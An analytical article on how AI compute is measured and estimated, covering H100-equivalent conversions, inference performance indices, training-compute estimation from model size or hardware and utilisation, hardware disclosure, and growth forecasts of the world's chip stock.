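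Analysts who estimate chip numbers from sales revenue face the same uncertainty about price. Epoch AI's method gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs (the B200 and B300 generation) shipped by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Nvidia publishes more about its sales than other chipmakers do. For the TPU v7, changing Broadcom's assumed margin from 65% to 50% lowers the estimated price from about $14,400 to $10,100, so the same spending implies 43% more chips.

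Margins can also change without technical progress. If competition from TPUs and Trainium pushed Nvidia's gross margin down from 75% to 60%, its prices would fall by 37.5%, and the same budget would buy 60% more GPUs.

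## Turning different chips into one unit

Adding a million Google TPUs to a million Nvidia GPUs requires a common unit. Epoch AI's database of chip sales uses the H100-equivalent, which rates each chip by its peak 8-bit speed. This rating is easy to calculate and works reasonably well for training, but it may understate a newer chip's advantage in serving AI agents tenfold, according to an index Epoch AI introduced in November 2026.

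### H100-equivalents

The conversion takes one line:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × chip's peak dense 8-bit rate / H100's peak dense 8-bit rate

A TPU v7 has a peak of 4,614 TFLOPS and an H100 has 1,979, so each TPU v7 counts as 2.33 H100s. Both figures must be dense rates, because dividing by the H100's sparse rate of 3,958 TFLOPS would halve the result.

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because readers can picture a number of chips more easily than a total such as 4.6 × 10^21 operations per second. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that the major AI labs now use this format widely for training and inference. It also argues that the choice of format rarely matters, since a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

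That last argument holds for most chips sold up to 2025 but fails for several newer ones. The table shows how many H100s each chip counts as.

| Chip | By 16-bit peak | By 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| AMD MI455X | 5.1 | 10.2 |

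A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic, as Reflection AI mostly did with Beam, gets less than half of a Rubin's rated 8-bit computing power. The error from using 8-bit ratings will grow as Rubin and MI455X chips make up more of the world's stock.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. The number of chips is uncertain too, because most companies don't disclose their sales. The top of most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. The totals include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and chips that owners have retired.

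### What counts as one chip

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. He was counting dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 3 million GPUs. Specifications and prices normally refer to the whole package. Each package has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so Nvidia had shipped the equivalent of about 7.6 million H100s. Applying that rating to each die instead would give 15.2 million.

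The same mistake would make a good estimate look bad. Epoch AI's estimate of Blackwell shipments is 15% below 3 million but 58% below 6 million.

Other chips have the same problem as Blackwell. Huawei's 910C joins two processors in one package, so a CloudMatrix 384 system contains 384 chips if an analyst counts packages and 768 if they count processors. AMD builds the MI455X from twelve pieces of silicon, or dies, some of which handle input and output. Estimates based on factory output tend to be in dies, while those based on server deliveries are in packages, so an analyst has to convert one to the other before adding them.

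Even identical packages can have different ratings. According to Epoch AI, a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 or GB300 system has a 10% higher FLOP/s rating than a standalone B200 or B300. Epoch AI uses the higher specifications for all, which slightly overstates the computing power of standalone GPUs.

Benchmarks also need to count GPUs consistently. When a system runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, SemiAnalysis' InferenceX site divides its output by the decode GPUs alone, according to doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026). This makes the output per GPU 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as dividing by all of them. doubleAI has an interest in this criticism because its own software competes with those systems. But a buyer pays for the prefill GPUs too, so the higher figure can't serve as a conversion rate for a whole fleet.

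### Uncertain specifications

Google gives a 4-bit peak of 12,600 TFLOPS for its TPU 8t but no 8-bit peak. If the chip is half as fast at 8 bits, as the old rule of thumb suggests, it counts as 3.2 H100s. If it is equally fast at both, like Trainium3, it counts as 6.4. Google's largest announced network, which has 134,000 TPU 8ts, would therefore count as 427,000 or 853,000 H100s.

The specifications of Chinese chips can be harder to establish. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100 if its 8-bit peak is 512 trillion operations per second, but that rating is uncertain. If the true peak were 640 trillion, the chip would count as 0.32, and estimates of Cambricon's total computing power would rise by a quarter for the same number of chips.

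The Siyuan figure is also for whole-number arithmetic, while the H100-equivalents of most other chips are based on floating-point arithmetic. Epoch AI accepts either. The GB300 is about 30 times slower with 8-bit whole numbers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so if chips were compared only by whole-number speed, one Siyuan 590 would count as three GB300s. Rating each chip by its faster 8-bit format avoids this absurd result, but it assumes that the two kinds of arithmetic are equally useful.

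### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's alternative for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which also counts memory and the links between chips. The index models a fixed set of agent workloads and uses the GB300 as its reference chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

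A rating for inference needs a fixed workload because the same hardware's output depends heavily on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from MLPerf Endpoints. With five requests at once, a Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32 per second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

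Request length matters about as much. In a separate model from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s could serve Kimi K2.6 if every user got at least 35 tokens per second. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as much, for requests with 128,000.

On the index's agent workloads, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The index also gives different values to chips that count as nearly the same number of H100-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, even though both use the same silicon.

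### Where a 25-fold gap can come from

The GB300's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the H100's, so bandwidth alone can't explain the gap either. A simple calculation (not Li's) shows how memory size and group size can multiply the advantage.

Suppose operators serve Kimi K2.6 to users with 100,000-token conversations. The model's 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, and each conversation's key-value cache takes up 3.5 gigabytes. On eight H100s, the weights occupy 62.5 of each chip's 80 gigabytes, leaving room for five conversations per chip. On 72 GB300s, the weights occupy only 7 of each chip's 288 gigabytes, leaving room for 80 conversations per chip.

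To produce one token for each of its users, a chip must read its share of the weights and all of its users' caches. If w is the chip's share of the weights, c is the cache for one conversation, n is the number of users per chip and s is the number of tokens per second for each user, the chip reads s × (w + n × c) bytes per second. This can't exceed its memory bandwidth, W. The chip's total output is s × n, so:

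maximum output per chip = (W − s × w) / c

The formula applies as long as the caches fit in memory. It subtracts the bandwidth the chip uses to reread weights and divides the rest among the conversations.

| | H100, group of 8 | B300, group of 8 | GB300, group of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Weights per chip | 62.5 GB | 62.5 GB | 6.9 GB |
| Conversations that fit per chip | 5 | 64 | 80 |
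| Output per chip at 45 tokens/s per user | 154 tokens/s | 1,482 tokens/s | 2,196 tokens/s |
| Output per chip at 50 tokens/s per user | 64 tokens/s | 1,393 tokens/s | 2,187 tokens/s |

The GB300's advantage over the H100 is 14-fold at 45 tokens per second and 34-fold at 50. At these speeds, the H100s use nearly all their bandwidth to read the weights, so a small increase in speed removes most of the bandwidth left for serving users. Above 54 tokens per second, they couldn't read the weights in time.

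This exaggerates the H100's disadvantage at the higher speed. The eight H100s would serve only about ten users, whose tokens would not use all of the model's experts, so the chips could skip reading some of the weights. The calculation also leaves out prefill, arithmetic and delays on the links. It gives a 25-fold advantage at about 49 tokens per second, but at that speed a GB300 in a group of 72 produces only 1.5 times as much as a B300 in a group of eight, compared with 1.9 times in the index. Traffic between chips might explain some of the difference.

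The GB300's advantage over the H100 is much smaller when they run a smaller model. Gemma 4 31B takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so its weights use little bandwidth on any of these systems. At 50 tokens per second, the GB300's advantage would be about 2.5-fold, the same as its advantage in 8-bit speed. The factor of 25 applies to large models with long contexts, not to every kind of inference. It would be even less suitable for training, where the GB300's peak speed is 2.5 times the H100's at both 16 and 8 bits.

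### How the ratings compare with measurements

Benchmarks support the index's claim that peak speed understates the performance of newer systems, but the results vary too much to confirm a particular ratio. NVIDIA reports that on AgentX, the GB300 delivered up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Measured in H100-equivalents, a GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H200. It draws twice the power, so its output per megawatt should be only about 1.3 times as high.

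Memory capacity could explain part of the jump from 15 to 80. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take 1,400 gigabytes, but a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. So the model would have to run across two servers with slower links between them, or keep some of its weights in the host computer's memory. Nvidia also chose which results to highlight, and "up to" means the most favourable point on each curve.

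Group size also had a larger effect in one test than in the index, with each GPU producing 4.4 times as many tokens per second in the larger group. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's B200 and measured 941 tokens per second per GPU in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026).

Chips with the same H100-equivalent rating can perform differently too. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's GB300 both count as 2.5 H100s. In the GLM 5.3 test by SemiAnalysis, the GB300 outperformed the MI355X per chip by 79% at the lowest of three user speeds, 67% at the middle one and 29% at the highest, so no single conversion rate between the two chips would be right at all three speeds.

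Software can change these rates faster than new hardware does. Wing VC describes an MI355X that served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after developers made three changes to an open-source program. Anyone who rated AMD's chips by the February measurement would have had to multiply the total by 19 three months later.

doubleAI used its own code-writing model, Maxwell, to optimise DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the B200. It reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM on the same GPUs, and better results than any comparable published GB300 system. But doubleAI compared only systems with up to four GPUs, so the test excluded the 72-GPU groups that account for much of the GB300's advantage. It shows that good software can outweigh one generation of hardware, and doesn't settle how the B200 compares with a full GB300 rack.

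A chip's output also depends on the equipment around it. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, who served 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours at a time. With fast shared storage for the key-value caches, the GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour as when they kept caches only in HBM. Without the storage, 60% of the prefill work was redoing earlier calculations. WEKA and Nebius sell such systems, but the result fits the earlier calculations of how much arithmetic a saved cache avoids.

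Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends comparing three kinds of evidence: tests of individual operations, roofline calculations, and benchmarks of whole models. If a chip does well on the first two and badly on the third, it probably needs better software. The guide also warns that a model benchmark is a snapshot of one model on one platform at one scale. A modelled index is more stable because it doesn't have to change whenever someone improves a serving program, but that means it can differ from what operators achieve.

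### One fleet, five totals

A hypothetical company has 500,000 chips: 200,000 H100s, 100,000 TPU v7s, 150,000 Trainium3s and 50,000 GB300s in groups of 72. The table shows five ways to convert them into H100 equivalents, in thousands.

| Chips | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Memory bandwidth | Inference index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100,000 TPU v7s | 233 | 233 | 233 | 221 | – |
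| 150,000 Trainium3s | 102 | 191 | 191 | 219 | – |
| 50,000 GB300s | 126 | 126 | 379 | 119 | 1,250 |
| Total | 661 | 750 | 1,003 | 760 | – |

The H100 and TPU v7 have no 4-bit arithmetic, so the 4-bit column uses their 8-bit rates. It compares every chip with the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The index column uses the 25-to-1 ratio for the GB300. Nexithon Technologies gives no index ratings for the TPU v7 or Trainium3. Figures are rounded, so the bandwidth column doesn't add up exactly.

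The fleet's total is 50% higher in the 4-bit column than in the 16-bit column, and the ranking of the chips changes even more. The GB300s contribute least by 8-bit speed and by memory bandwidth, but most by 4-bit speed. On the index, the GB300s count for more than six times as much as the H100s, although there are only a quarter as many.

The 8-bit and bandwidth totals are almost the same because gains for some chips partly offset losses for others. Changing the unit from 8-bit speed to bandwidth adds 28,000 H100-equivalents for the Trainium3s and subtracts 19,000 for the TPUs and GB300s combined. The choice of unit still matters for a company with mostly Trainium3s, whose total would rise by 15%.

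Trainium3 could rank much higher on an inference index than its peak speed implies. It has half the GB300's 8-bit rate, yet EconoTimes reports that it came out 4% ahead in an AgentX test. If Trainium3 matched the GB300 on the index, the 150,000 Trainium3s would count as 3.75 million H100s and would be by far the most valuable part of the fleet, although they are the least valuable by 16-bit speed. One test of one model isn't enough to justify that rating, and EconoTimes warns that results may differ on other workloads. Still, analysts who use only 8-bit speed to compare Amazon's inference capacity with that of Nvidia's customers could be underestimating Amazon considerably.

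### The case for peak operations

Before Epoch AI introduced the index, it defended operations per second as the "single most useful metric", because performing operations is the basic purpose of an AI chip. The strongest support for this view is that training is usually compute-bound and takes the same total number of operations on any chip, so a peak rate and a plausible utilisation are enough to estimate roughly what a fleet could train.

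Peak rates are also stable and easy to check. The MI355X's specification did not change between February and May 2026, although its measured speed on one model rose nineteenfold. Regulators have similar reasons to prefer specifications, and the US export-control measure, total processing performance, is also calculated from peak rates.

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that peak FLOP/s is a theoretical ceiling. Utilisation is typically 35–50% for well-optimised work and can be as low as 10–20% for other work. H100-equivalents become misleading when one chip gets much closer to its peak than another on the same job. Low utilisation alone doesn't make them misleading, because if every chip reached 40% of its peak, the ratios between them would stay the same.

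In training, such differences are often around twofold and depend on the model and the developer as well as the chip. In serving large models to agents, they can apparently reach tenfold. Peak operations are therefore a reasonable single measure of training capacity, provided the analyst uses the number format in which developers actually train. For inference, an index that includes memory and the links between chips is likely to be more accurate, even if its exact ratios are uncertain.

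Analysts can avoid committing to either unit by publishing the number of chips of each type, as Epoch AI's database does. Readers can't recover the mix of chips from a converted total alone. A total of 750,000 H100-equivalents could describe 750,000 H100s or 297,000 GB300s. At the index's ratio of 25 H100s to one GB300, the H100s would have the agent-serving capacity of 30,000 GB300s, about a tenth of the capacity of the 297,000 GB300s.

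## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Few developers publish how much computation they used to train a model, so forecasters and regulators often have to estimate it. They can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training text, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described both methods in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, and analysts still use them.

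### Counting from the model

For a language model, the count is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the six operations cover both the forward and the backward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, meaning the weights each token passes through. Reflection AI's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Using all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 times the correct 3.3 × 10^24.

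The rule leaves out the operations in attention that don't use the model's weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters and inputs of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* counts 45 billion operations per token from the weights and another 13 billion from attention. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei chips, would count half as much for attention, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The rule misses a smaller share of the operations for large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, got 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the simple rule and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

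The formula doesn't depend on the chip, so Beam's total would be the same on TPUs or H100s, and in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. But the analyst needs the numbers of active parameters and tokens, which many companies treat as trade secrets.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four terms:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The number of chips, training time, peak rate and utilisation all depend on the type of chip. A developer with faster chips needs fewer of them, or less time. The peak rate varies with the chip and the number format, and utilisation varies with how well the model and software suit the chip. The number of chips can also be ambiguous. HyperParallel-FSDP uses a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per chip, roughly half the rate of a Huawei 910C package, so it apparently counts the package's two processors separately.

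Suppose a developer runs 2,500 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The result depends on which peak rate the analyst uses:

| Peak rate | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 TFLOPS | 2,500 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1,979 TFLOPS | 2,500 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two results fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The second is probably too high, because utilisation usually drops when developers switch to 8-bit arithmetic. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, found that 8-bit training on H100s was about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training. At that ratio, the 2,500 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, running at 30% of their 8-bit peak.

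For Beam, the hardware method and the count from the model agree to within 10%. Reflection AI used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days and gives each chip's peak as 2,250 TFLOPS. With Beam's 18% average utilisation and 77% productive time, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But an outsider who knew only the chips and dates, and assumed 40% utilisation, would get just over 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the right answer and would wrongly put Beam above the EU threshold.

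Utilisation also has to be multiplied by the same peak rate that was used to calculate it. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 2,500 TFLOPS, which is higher than the peak behind Reflection AI's utilisation figure, so multiplying the two would add 11% to the estimate.

The Joint Research Centre recommends the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, Epoch AI prefers counting from the model, because hardware estimates usually require a guess at utilisation. Both preferences make sense, because a regulator can ask a developer for its logs, while Epoch AI has to work mostly from public information.

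### Measured utilisation

Developers report utilisation from under 20% to about 60% of the 16-bit peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, gives a utilisation figure for a small cluster of H100s. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) analysed 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes Huawei's training of a 718-billion-parameter model on its Ascend chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also on Ascend chips.

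| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| ZGCM-1, in 8-bit format | H100s | about 60% of the 16-bit peak |
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| 608 jobs (Pedersen and colleagues) | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% on average |
| Beam, main training phase | 6,144 GB300s | 18% on average |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, further training | Ascend 910Cs | 34% |

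Both Ascend teams started much lower, at 19% and 12%, and reached the higher figures by improving their software and how they split the model across the chips. An analyst who knows only that a developer used Ascends could therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of three.

Comparable figures for current TPUs are hard to find, and definitions of utilisation differ. For GPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, divides the operations in a training step by the length of the whole step. For TPUs, it divides them by only the time the chips spend running those operations. Idle time therefore lowers only the GPU figure, so a TPU could appear better used than a GPU when it is not.

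Even a developer's own figure can be badly wrong. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, one 288-GPU job had a reported utilisation of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet, but the GPUs' hardware counters showed 26%. The training software had counted about three times too many operations because its calculation used wider rows of numbers than the model's experts actually processed. After a correction, the reported figure fell to 18%.

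### Why utilisation falls

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak rate, but they speed up only part of the work. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia report on its training software, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. If 8-bit arithmetic halves that 70% and everything else takes as long as before, a training step takes 65% of the original time, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. A run that reached 40% of the 16-bit peak would then reach only 31% of the 8-bit peak. With a 50% share, training is 1.3 times as fast and utilisation of the 8-bit peak is 27%. The estimate for the dense model agrees with the speed-up of 1.5 times for ZGCM-1 and with *LLMQ*, which measured a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models.

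The multiplications themselves also speed up less than the peak figures imply. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests on a GB200, 8-bit multiplication was 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit instead of twice as fast, and 4-bit was 3.4 times as fast instead of four. Part of the shortfall comes from handling the scale factors used with short formats.

Some developers avoid the apparent drop in utilisation by dividing achieved throughput by the chip's 16-bit peak, whatever format they train in. Format-Aware Fusion notes that 4-bit training can exceed 100% utilisation by this measure. Anyone who multiplied such a figure by the 4-bit peak would overstate training compute fourfold on a GB200.

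Larger clusters tend to lower utilisation because each chip has a smaller share of the model and spends more time exchanging data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead of one common arrangement at 10–15% with 64 GPUs. Splitting the model's layers into four successive stages can leave chips idle for another 15–25% of the time, because later stages wait for earlier ones. Utilisation tends to be lower still for mixture-of-experts models because they do less arithmetic per token and also send tokens between chips. In one profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascends, communication took 52% of the time the chips spent running programs.

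Large clusters also fail more often. Beam lost about an hour to a typical restart, including a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal utilisation. Failures can be less disruptive than this. The Joint Research Centre cites an estimate that Llama 3 lost only about 1% of its utilisation to them, although a GPU failed roughly every three hours.

Cluster size is still a poor guide to utilisation. Among the 608 jobs, those with 8 GPUs averaged 29%, those with 1,024 averaged 35%, and those with 5,888 averaged 14%. The model and the quality of the software apparently mattered more.

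### Mixed formats and repeated operations

Many training runs use several number formats at once, and then no single peak rate applies. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from the share of operations in each format. If a GB200 does half its operations at 16 bits (2,500 TFLOPS) and half at 8 bits (5,000 TFLOPS), the first half takes twice as long as the second. The effective peak is:

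1 / (0.5 / 2,500 + 0.5 / 5,000) = 3,333 TFLOPS

A simple average would give 3,750. In a real run on 6,144 GB200s, the developers switched from mixed formats to 16-bit alone for debugging. The chips did about the same amount of work per second, but reported utilisation, calculated with the same method, rose because the effective peak had fallen.

Recomputation also complicates the estimate. Training needs the intermediate results of the forward pass again during the backward pass. If they don't fit in memory, the software discards them and recalculates them when needed. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. One Nvidia team reported 26% utilisation for a video model, while the hardware counters showed 34%. Counting the repeated operations raised the reported figure to 33%.

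Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. An estimate based on hardware counters includes repeated operations, which use the chips but don't train the model any further, so it can be a third higher than the count from the model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act let developers leave these operations out.

### Reinforcement learning

Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks, using more than twice the chip-time of Beam's main training phase. For every GPU that updated the model, four to five others generated the attempts the model learned from.

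Applying the main phase's 18% utilisation to all these GPUs would give 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the compute of the main phase. This is almost certainly far too high, because generating text uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. The alternative is to count two operations per active parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on. Beam produced more than 100 million attempts. If the average attempt had 10,000 tokens and Reflection AI trained once on each attempt, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the main phase. With 100,000 tokens per attempt, it would be 56%. This estimate therefore depends on the length of the attempts as much as the main phase's estimate depends on its number of tokens.

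Analysts also disagree about which computation to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only the first large training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Beam shows that this argument no longer holds for every model. Counting only the operations that update the weights can also miss most of the computation. In the Joint Research Centre's example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much computation to choose each move as to train on it.

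### What developers disclose about hardware

In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) checked how often developers reveal which chips they used for training. They studied the 4,000 models that, as of early May 2026, were most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Their software searched each model's description page, and its research paper and code repository if it had them, for signs of chips from 14 makers. A strong sign, such as a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough on its own. They used a language model to judge weaker signs.

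The search found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. For at least 40% of the models, it found no sign of any chip. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose own training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend, although press reports say DeepSeek has used it too. For comparison, Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for 38% of closed models. Some of those entries come from outside reports, so developers themselves disclosed the hardware for a smaller share.

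The 41% figure may overstate disclosure, because a mention of CUDA can mean only that the finished model runs on Nvidia GPUs. The search left out some chipmakers, including Cerebras, which has trained models on its own hardware. Knowing the chipmaker doesn't help much in estimating compute, because Nvidia's GPUs alone differ several-fold in peak rate, and the analyst still needs the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation.

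The largest developers are no more open about their hardware. Ríos and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company says which chips it used to train each model.

### Realistic error ranges

The earlier example of 2,500 chips running for 90 days shows how much an estimate narrows when we know which chip was used. The table assumes utilisation of 15–50% at 16 bits and up to 35% at 8 bits. The low end allows for time lost to failures, as in Beam's case.

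| What the analyst knows | Training compute (FLOP) | Error either way from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 H100s, 16-bit training | 2.9 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 times |
| 2,500 H100s, unknown format | 2.9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 times |
| 2,500 chips, anything from a Trainium2 to a GB300 | 1.9 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.2 times |

If the chips could also be Nvidia Rubins, the top of the last range rises to 1.2 × 10^26, and the estimate could be off by a factor of about eight in either direction. Uncertainty about the number of chips or the training time adds to this error.

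Epoch AI's confidence classes are somewhat wider, with 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. An estimate for a run with known hardware and typical utilisation is "confident". The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI can infer training compute from a model's benchmark scores by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute it knows. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

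A realistic error in estimating training compute is a factor of two to three if the analyst knows the type and number of chips and the training time. It is closer to ten if the type of chip is unknown, and about thirty if the number and time are also guesses. Developers could narrow these ranges without naming a chip by publishing the number of active parameters and training tokens. For 23 models with enough information to use both methods, the Joint Research Centre found that estimates based on chips and training time differed from those based on parameters and tokens by an average factor of 1.4.

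## Forecasts built on chip counts and trend lines

Forecasts of AI progress often start from spending or chip sales. The forecaster converts dollars into operations per second, then into the models developers could train and the tokens they could serve, and finally estimates how capable the models will be. The mix of chips matters mainly in the first conversion, because some chips provide much more computing power per dollar than others. It also matters when estimating tokens, because chips with the same peak speed can differ several-fold in how well they serve models.

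### From spending to operations per second

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) briefly works through the first steps of such a forecast. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends imply that computing power grows about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3), and Epoch AI estimates two to three times.

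The 30% is a long-run average, and the gain in any one year depends on which chips buyers choose. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI weighted 24 types of chip by how much buyers spent on each. By that measure, performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and 2025. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and H200, then roughly doubled as they switched to Blackwell GPUs. The table shows how much this affects a forecast that assumes 70% growth in spending.

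| Period | Gain in performance per dollar | Implied growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024, annual rate | 6% | 1.8 times a year |
| 2024 compared with 2023 | 23% | 2.1 times |
| Average for 2023–2025 | 49% | 2.5 times a year |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | 91% | 3.2 times |

The buyer matters too, because Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to cost. By Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, moving a fifth of all chip spending from Nvidia's GB300 to Google's TPU v6e would have bought about 30% more computing power. After that one-off gain, computing power would grow at the same rate as before.

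Forecasters can also estimate computing power from electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed a mix of Nvidia GPUs for each year and converted these figures to about 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electricity capacity roughly tripled while estimated computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer GPUs do more operations per watt.

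OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, it would have about 11 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 ratio. If all its chips were Nvidia Rubins, installed as densely as Nvidia says is possible, it would have 19 million by 16-bit speed or 42 million by 8-bit speed. OpenAI will certainly have a mix of older and newer chips, but the range shows that estimating computing power from gigawatts also requires knowing the type of chip and the number format.

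### How fast the world's stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI publishes two growth rates for the world's AI computing power, both measured in H100-equivalents based on peak 8-bit speed. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubles every seven months. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

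The two rates differ mainly because they start at different dates. Both are based on sales of new chips, although the first appears to describe the total stock. Epoch AI calculated that rate, 3.3, by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. Sales grew almost sixfold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, and only the longer series includes that surge. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales in the data behind the 3.3 grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

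Adding up the quarterly estimates gives the stock itself, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth in sales | Total sold since 2022 | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6 times | 1.6 | 5.6 times |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1 times | 6.9 | 4.4 times |
| 2025 | about 13 | 2.5 times | about 20 | 2.9 times |

The last row uses Epoch AI's rounded total for 2025 because the quarterly figures for the end of that year were incomplete. Growth has clearly slowed, although the early growth rates are too high because the data leave out all chips sold before 2022 and cover only Nvidia and Google until 2024.

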